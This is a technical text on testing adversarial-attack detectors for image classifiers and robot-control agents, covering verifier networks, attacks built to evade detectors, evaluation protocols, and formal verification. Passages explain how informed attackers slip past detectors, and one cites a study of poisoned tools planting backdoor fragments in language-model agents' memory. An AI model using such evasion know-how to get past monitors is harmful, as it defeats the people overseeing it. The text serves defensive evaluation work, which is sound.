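In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report detection rates at fixed false positive rates. They train a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the original label to pictures that fool the classifier. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier labels a picture "dog" and the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.8. Running both networks takes 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds per picture, which is fast enough for a robot's control loop.

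The training pictures have to fool both the classifier and the current verifier. They also have to produce activity inside the classifier that resembles its typical response to the wrong class. Vashagh and Razavi-Far call this typical response an activation signature. The verifier doesn't use signatures after training.

They tested the verifier on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and larger pictures (STL-10). The attacker knew the verifier and targeted it directly. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the verifier caught, averaged over three training runs.

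| Pictures | PGD, FPR of 5% | PGD, FPR of 1% | Euclidean attack, FPR of 5% | Euclidean attack, FPR of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8% | 21.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| SVHN | 41.7% | 24.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| STL-10 | 46.9% | 29.0% | 62.0% | 47.2% |

Four older detectors, including a version of the Mahalanobis distance, caught at most 2.4% of PGD attacks at a 5% false-positive rate when attacked directly in the same way. Catching around 40% is therefore a large improvement, although most attacks still go undetected.

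The verifier did equally well against two other attacks that it hadn't been trained on, both with the same limit of 8/255 on the largest change. The Euclidean attack instead limits the total size of the perturbation, so it can change a few pixels by more than 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier flagged a smaller share of these attacked pictures than of clean ones. STL-10 was an exception, and it isn't clear why. Training against an informed attacker therefore doesn't ensure protection against unseen attacks either.

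The signatures contributed little to detection. Without them, the AUROC for PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.79 to 0.83, and the share of attacks that got through fell from 57% to 51%. They helped by making the verifier more accurate on clean pictures from CIFAR-10 and, to a lesser extent, SVHN. Training against the informed attacker mattered much more. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed it, 99.8% of attacks got through.

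These modest rates are easier to believe than the near-perfect ones in many earlier papers. On CIFAR-10, the verifier had an FPR of about 5% and missed 61% of PGD attacks, and the classifier mislabelled 7% of clean images. By Tramèr's bound, these rates imply that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 27% at 4/255, well below the 79% that the best classifier had already achieved. A stronger attack could lower the detection rate, as it could for the recurrent autoencoder of Xiong and colleagues.

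### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector that an informed attacker can evade may still reduce the damage, because evading it restricts what the attacker can do. In experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues on Pendulum, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the learned illusory attack did 66% to 71% of the damage of the ordinary attack with the same budget, so staying hidden reduced the damage by roughly a third. On CartPole the reduction was less than 1%, since a small error is enough to make the pole fall.

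Partial detection is also useful when an attacker needs to succeed many times. Suppose an attacker must submit ten attacked pictures, and a detector catches each one with 39% probability at a 5% FPR. If the system blocks anyone with three or more flagged pictures out of ten, it stops about 81% of attackers and about 1% of honest users, assuming the errors are independent.

An attacker with a private copy of the detector can avoid alarms by testing every picture first and submitting only those that pass. At a detection rate of 39%, the attacker has to test an average of 1.6 pictures to find one that passes, which is too few to be much of a deterrent. An attacker who doesn't know the detector's exact weights and threshold can't be sure a picture will pass, so every submission risks an alarm.

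An attacker who alters a robot's observations has less freedom to choose inputs, even with a copy of the detector. The camera supplies a new frame every 50 milliseconds, so the attacker has only that long to find a perturbation that changes the robot's action and passes the detector. If none exists, the attacker can leave the frame alone and wait. Waiting hardly hinders the attack early in a slow task, but it may mean missing the only moment when a wrong action would have done harm.

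## How to test a detector for these weaknesses

An attacker chooses the kind, strength and timing of an attack, so a test that covers only a few convenient combinations will overstate how well a detector works. The tester also makes choices, such as where to set the threshold and which episodes to count. Making these choices before seeing any results prevents the results from biasing them in the detector's favour.

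### Deciding what counts as a detection

As a hypothetical example, a robot arm acts 20 times a second in episodes of 500 steps. Before collecting data, the tester writes down what the detector receives, what an alarm triggers and how soon the alarm must come. If the detector reads the joint sensors as well as the camera, the tester also states whether the attacker can alter the joint-sensor readings, because the phantom-arm result depended on those readings being safe from tampering. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers.

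Suppose the arm must stop when an alarm is raised, and an alarm is useful only within 15 steps of the attack's onset. An attack counts as detected if the first alarm comes within those 15 steps. An alarm before onset is a false alarm. It would already have stopped the arm, so the tester excludes that episode from the detection rate and reports the number of excluded episodes.

The tester has to know the onset to score the alarms, but the detector must not receive it. *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests detectors on cooperating language-model agents, where a poisoned tool writes fragments into an agent's memory. It defines the onset as the step at which the tool first writes a fragment, and withholds this from every detector.

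### Keeping the data apart

The tester needs several sets of episodes, each with one purpose.

| Data | Purpose |
| --- | --- |
| Training episodes | Build the detector, using only the attack families its designer may know |
| Clean calibration episodes | Set the threshold |
| Clean test episodes | Measure false alarms |
| Benign-shift episodes | Measure false alarms after harmless changes, such as a new camera or a worn joint |
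| Attacked test episodes, grouped by family | Measure detection |

The tester has to keep all frames from an episode in the same set. If the tester shuffles individual frames, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both the calibration and test sets, and the test no longer measures how the detector handles new episodes.

Less obvious leaks are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 security papers and found that in 73% of them, at least some information from the test data, or other information unavailable in practice, had influenced the design. A designer can cause such a leak by scaling each sensor reading with an average taken over the whole dataset, or by removing outliers from the whole dataset. Removing outliers is especially misleading for a detector, because the strangest clean episodes are the most likely to cause false alarms. Arp and colleagues advise setting the test data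 aside during collection and not using it until the final evaluation.

Clean and attacked data also have to come from the same source. Arp and colleagues showed this with DREBIN, a detector of malicious Android apps. It caught 96.4% of malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless apps came from Google Play, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. Google Play's web address was among the five features that most strongly indicated a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to recognise the store.

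A tester could make the same mistake by recording clean episodes on the real arm and attacked ones in a simulator. Even if both are recorded on one machine, the attack software may round or compress every frame it handles. Running the clean episodes through the same software with the perturbation set to zero removes that difference.

### Freezing the threshold

Next, the tester sets the threshold on the clean calibration episodes, records it, and measures the false positive rate (FPR) on the clean test episodes before scoring any attacks. If the designer later changes the threshold because the detector missed an attack family, that family has become tuning data, and the tester needs to replace it with another.

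*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* applies a version of this rule to compare detectors fairly. Every detector has the same false-alarm limit on 1,101 attack-free runs. The data are split into parts called folds, and each detector's threshold is the most sensitive one that stays within the limit on the training folds. The comparison also includes the false-alarm rate on the fold that wasn't used to set the threshold.

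The same study includes a deliberately simple baseline that scores each observation separately, using features such as how random its characters look. Comparing a detector with such a baseline shows whether its memory of earlier steps improves detection. For the arm, the Mahalanobis distance of the current observation would work as the baseline.

### Varying onset, duration and strength

A detector with a warm-up period, a long window or a score that drifts can detect attacks well at one onset and badly at another. The tester therefore combines several onsets with several durations and strengths. For the arm, attacks could start at steps 1, 100, 250 and 400, and at the latest step that leaves room for the whole attack. They could last 1, 5, 25 or 100 steps. With three strengths, this gives 60 combinations for each attack family.

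The tests should include attacks on the first and last steps of an episode, even though these are awkward to test. When an attack starts at step 1, the detector has no clean history to compare with. When an attack covers only the last five steps, the episode ends before the detection deadline, so the tester counts detections made before the episode ends and reports them separately.

Fixed onsets work for measuring how performance changes over an episode, but a designer who knows them could tune for them. It helps to add a set of episodes with random onsets and another in which the attacker picks the most damaging moment. Task length also matters. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that one detection method may raise many false alarms in short tasks because it has few actions to judge by. A designer who plans to use the arm for both 100-step and 500-step tasks should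 include clean episodes of both lengths.

The tester should run attacks at a range of strengths, because weak attacks can still do harm and strong ones aren't always harder to detect. The tester should also record how often attacks at each strength change the agent's behaviour when no detector is present. Otherwise, a low detection rate might come from perturbations that didn't affect the agent.

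### Leaving out whole attack families

The tester keeps some attack families out of every design decision and reports results for each family separately, because an average could hide low detection rates for some of them. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces an attack called AAT and uses game-playing agents to test two detectors that need no knowledge of how AAT works. The detectors mostly caught more than 70% of perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and from an attack called Skip, but their detection rates were significantly lower for AAT and for an attack that uses a generative model. The rates also differed between games, so a tester can't assume that results from one task carry over to another.

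AAT's designers also measured its performance, so they had a reason to choose detectors it could evade. Similarly, a detector's designer has a reason to choose attacks it can catch. It is therefore best if someone else chooses the held-out attack families and includes at least one that changes the observations in a way unlike anything in training, such as by replaying frames or adding a phantom arm.

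### Checking that the attack was strong enough

A held-out attack that wasn't designed to evade the detector doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who knows about it. The tester therefore also runs an attack designed to evade it. If this attack fails, either the detector is good or the search for a perturbation was poor.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to tell these apart for image classifiers. They plant an adversarial picture that they know exists and check whether the attack can find one. For each clean picture, the procedure is as follows:

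1. Make many copies with small random changes, and at least one copy with a change of the full permitted size. Redraw the latter until the detector doesn't flag it.
2. Keep the classifier's earlier layers but replace its last layer with a new one. Train the new layer to put the slightly changed copies in one class and the strongly changed copy in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
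3. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, with the detector in place. The attack succeeds if it finds any permitted change that switches the class and goes unflagged.
4. Try a similar number of random changes. If they succeed about as often as the attack does, the test was too easy to be informative.

An attack's test score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. If the detector rarely flags pictures in this artificial task, an attack that ignores it could still pass. The researchers therefore add an inverted test, in which the detector flags the planted picture and the attack has to find a picture that both switches the class and gets flagged. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one of the two tests.

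Zimmermann and colleagues applied these tests to the published evaluations of 13 defences, including three detectors set to an FPR of 5%. The original attack failed the tests in 11 of these evaluations. One of the 11 was for a detector that monitors activity in the classifier's earlier layers. The original attack targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The researchers then built an attack that fooled the classifier while imitating the internal activity of an ordinary picture. This attack scored 0.99 and cut the defence's accuracy under attack from the reported 99% to below 12%.

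Sometimes an attack misses planted pictures because of an ordinary programming error. The original attack on one defence, which had no detector, found only 4% of them. The classifier changed during the attack because some of its layers kept updating. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those layers and raised the number of search steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted picture and reduced the defence's accuracy from 60% to at most 1%.

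A pass doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since two flawed evaluations passed. In one, the attack tried to move each picture away from the label the classifier had given it, even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the defences they targeted, so a low score means only that the tester should distrust any claim that the attack found no weakness.

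The published tests work on single images and, in their basic form, on classifiers whose last layer is linear. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend that designers of other defences build their own versions. For the arm, a tester could alter the policy so that one known, undetected perturbation at step 300 makes the arm swing outwards, then check whether the attack finds both the step and the perturbation.

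Two checks that take less work also help. If an attack fails even when it is allowed to change the observation without limit, the attack is faulty. If the reported robustness implies, by Tramèr's reduction, a classifier far better than any known, the tester should look for a stronger attack before believing the result.

### Counting attacks that succeed without an alarm

An attacker needs to fool the model and avoid the alarm, so neither rate alone measures the remaining danger. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, combine them in the attack success rate under detection:

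ASRD = FNR × ASR,

where ASR is the share of pictures on which the attack fools the classifier, and FNR is the share of those attacks that the detector misses. They tested a simple detector that looks for unusual patterns in a picture's spatial frequencies. The table gives results for CIFAR10. The last column is calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures.

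| Attack | Fools the classifier | Missed by the detector | Succeeds without an alarm | FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.1% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 3% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 10% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 44% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 54.7% | 54.7% | 42% |

AutoAttack combines four attacks and is a standard test of how well classifiers resist perturbations, but it is a poor test of the detector here because its perturbations are large enough to detect easily. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output, evades the detector and fools the classifier about eight times as often as AutoAttack. The detector flags 45% of DeepFool's images and 42% of clean ones, so it can barely distinguish them.

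The FPR has to accompany the ASRD because a detector can bring the ASRD to zero by flagging everything. In one entry for small ImageNet images, the detector missed only 0.3% of DeepFool's attacks, but its F1 score implies that it also flagged nearly 100% of clean images. Lorenz and colleagues put an asterisk there instead of an ASRD. Fixing the FPR before scoring any attack would have prevented the problem.

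The formula also goes wrong if the tester measures the FNR over all attacks rather than successful ones. Suppose half of the attacks fool the classifier and the detector catches all of them, while the other half fail and go unflagged. The attack success rate and the FNR are both 50%, so their product is 25%, even though no successful attack went undetected. Counting the attacks that both fool the classifier and evade the detector avoids this error.

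An attack on the arm succeeds if no alarm comes before the deadline and the attack either causes a collision or lowers the return by an amount the tester chose beforehand. The tester should report missed harmless attacks separately.

### Running the agent with the detector in place

Scoring a detector on recorded episodes can't show what happens after an alarm, because the recorded arm carries on regardless of the alarm. In use, the arm stops or switches to a denoiser, which changes the later observations. An imperfect estimate from the denoiser may move the arm into an unusual position and set off further alarms, which a test on recordings would miss.

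The tester therefore runs the agent in four conditions, with and without the attack and with and without the detector, using the same starting positions in each. Suppose the average returns are as follows.

| | Without detector | With detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 100 | 96 |
| Attack | 20 | 70 |

The detector lowers the return by 4 points in a clean episode and raises it by 50 in an attacked one. It therefore raises the average return only if attackers alter more than 4 in 54 episodes, or about 7%. The tester also counts collisions, because rare disasters can have little effect on the average.

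The attacker should be able to adapt in this test as well. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) treats attack and detection as a game between two learning systems. The attacker falsifies reported travel times on a road network to increase the vehicles' total travel time. The detector receives the same altered times as the vehicles. At each step it is penalized for every vehicle still on the road, and a false alarm adds a fixed penalty. A procedure called PSRO alternates between training a new attacker against the existing detectors and a new detector against the existing attackers.

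This links detection to the harm of longer journeys, since an alarm is worth raising only if it shortens journeys by more than the penalty. The result still depends on how well the learned attacker searches and on the size of the penalty, so the tester should vary the penalty and check the final detector against a newly trained attacker.

### What to report

The results should include:

- false alarms per step and the share of clean episodes with at least one, for the clean test episodes and for each benign shift;
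- the true positive rate (TPR) at the frozen threshold for each attack family, onset and duration, next to the FPR measured at that threshold;
- the share of attacks detected before the deadline, with attacks that never caused an alarm counted as misses;
- the agent's return and the number of serious failures in all four conditions;
- the results for each random seed used to train the detector;
- 95% intervals that treat the episode, not the step, as the unit.

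Arp and colleagues suggest that testers who also report an AUROC compute the area only over false positive rates that users could tolerate, so that a detector gets no credit for performing well at thresholds nobody would use.

A single overall detection rate can hide a serious weakness. In a hypothetical test of 200 attacked episodes, most attacks are continuous, and the rest are brief and start late.

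| Attack | Episodes | Detected | TPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous | 160 | 158 | 99% |
| Brief and late | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The pooled rate of 85% depends on the tester's mix of attacks. With 180 continuous attacks and 20 brief ones, the same detector would score about 92%. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use only brief attacks, which the detector catches 30% of the time. A confidence interval around the pooled rate doesn't help, because it runs from about 79% to 89%, well above the rate for brief attacks.

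Small samples can hide a weakness even when the tester reports each kind of attack separately. If the detector catches all 20 attacks of one kind, its true miss rate m could still be well above zero. The chance of seeing no misses is (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% at

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%.

At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore claim only that the detector misses no more than about 14% of such attacks. With ten episodes, the number used for each of AD³'s perfect results in Pong, the limit is 26%. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 episodes without a miss, and 1% takes 299.

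Counting steps instead of episodes makes a small test look much larger than it is. Suppose 20 attacked episodes have 300 attacked steps each, and the detector flags every attacked step in 18 episodes and none in the other two. It flags 90% of the 6,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 89% to 91%. But the detector succeeded in only 18 of 20 episodes, which gives an interval of about 70% to 97%. When episodes contain a mix of flagged and unflagged steps, the tester can resample whole episodes with replacement many times, recalculate the rate for each sample and report the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates.

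The tester has to train the detector several times with different seeds and report every result, because results can vary as widely between seeds as Zaro's did. Running more test episodes on a single trained detector doesn't measure this variation.

Testing a full grid takes a long time. With six attack families, the arm's test has 360 combinations. Running 59 episodes of each makes 21,240 episodes, which would take a real arm about 148 hours at 25 seconds per episode. A simulator can run many episodes at once, but a tester with only a real arm has to choose which combinations to run. One solution is to test every onset and duration at a single strength, then try the other strengths only where the detector did worst.

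The worst result in a large grid is partly due to chance. If the detector's true detection rate were 95% in all 360 combinations, the lowest observed rate would typically be around 85%. The tester should therefore repeat the worst few combinations with new episodes and report the new rates.

### What formal verification can prove

A tester can try many attacks and still miss one that works. Formal verification instead attempts a proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size. A verification program checks whether any input within distance ε of a given clean input both fools the classifier and passes the detector. It finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

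In *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, Joosse (2021) tested nine small detectors protecting a handwritten-digit classifier with one hidden layer of 32 neurons. Joosse trained the detectors on fast gradient sign method attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. He then checked, for each of 200 clean pictures, whether a change of at most 0.002 per pixel could fool the classifier without causing an alarm.

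One detector was 99.99% accurate on the ordinary test and missed only 2 of 9,540 attacked pictures. But the verification program found an undetected adversarial picture near each of the 200 clean pictures. Across the nine detectors, those that missed fewer attacked pictures on the ordinary test tended to have more undetected adversarial pictures near the clean ones (a correlation of −0.80). Joosse suggests that the detectors had become too specialised in the attack they trained on.

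The difference in size could also explain the result. A detector that learned to recognise changes of 0.1 in the raw picture is unlikely to react to changes one fiftieth as large. It is also surprising that such small changes could fool the digit reader on all 200 pictures. Anyone who repeats the experiment should run each picture the program finds through the original network and detector, which takes almost no time and would expose an error in the encoding.

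Proofs are hard because the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The common ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If the permitted perturbations could push the input to either side of zero, the neuron is undecided, and an exact method may have to examine both cases. N undecided neurons can produce up to 2ᴺ cases, which is about 4 billion for 32 neurons and more than 10⁹⁰ for 300. A larger ε leaves more neurons undecided. Joosse chose an ε of 0.002 partly because larger values quickly lengthened the calculation, while at 0.002 no query took more than a minute.

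Faster methods calculate a range for each neuron instead of examining every case. If x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for each output. These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. If two neurons both output x, their difference is always zero, but a method that uses only their separate ranges of 0.4 to 0.6 gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 for the difference. The method may then fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

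Designers can train a system so that these ranges stay narrow enough for a proof. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) built networks that can either label a picture or put it in one of several "abstain" classes, which serve as the detector. The proof must show that, for every permitted perturbation, the correct class or an abstain class scores at least as high as each wrong class. Several abstain classes instead of one raised the share of pictures with such a proof by more than 5% on CIFAR10.

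Their results also show that the new network makes more errors on clean pictures. On handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, it got 4.97% of clean pictures wrong, and projected gradient descent succeeded on 3.91%. A network trained with the same kind of ranges but no abstain class got 2.27% of clean pictures wrong, and the attack succeeded on 6.68%. These attack rates come from running the attack, so they aren't proven limits.

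*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems that verification programs now attempt. The table lists some of them, with the number of inputs that can vary in each.

| Problem | Network parameters | Inputs that can vary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
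| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Detection of unusual data | 342,000–855,000 | 792 |
| Image classification with VGGNet16 | 138 million | about 150,000 |

A problem's inclusion in the competition doesn't mean that the programs solved it, and the problems for the large image network include easy cases in which only one pixel may change. Designers still simplify networks much for verification. The vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of clean CIFAR10 pictures correctly. The programs had 100 seconds for each proof, which covered changes of at most 1/255 per pixel.

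A proof covers only the inputs and perturbations specified in the verification query, so it doesn't cover an unchecked clean image, a larger change, or a rotation that changes the values of many pixels by more than ε. For an agent, a proof about one observation doesn't limit the effect of many altered observations in a row. Even for Hopper, with 11 numbers per observation, an attacker who can alter 500 steps controls 5,500 inputs, and a proof covering all of them would also need a model of how the robot moves in response. Some verification programs can analyse a controller together with the machine it controls, but the controller problems in the competition have at most six varying inputs. For now, a tester can verify a small detector one observation at a time but has to rely on attacks to test it over a whole episode.
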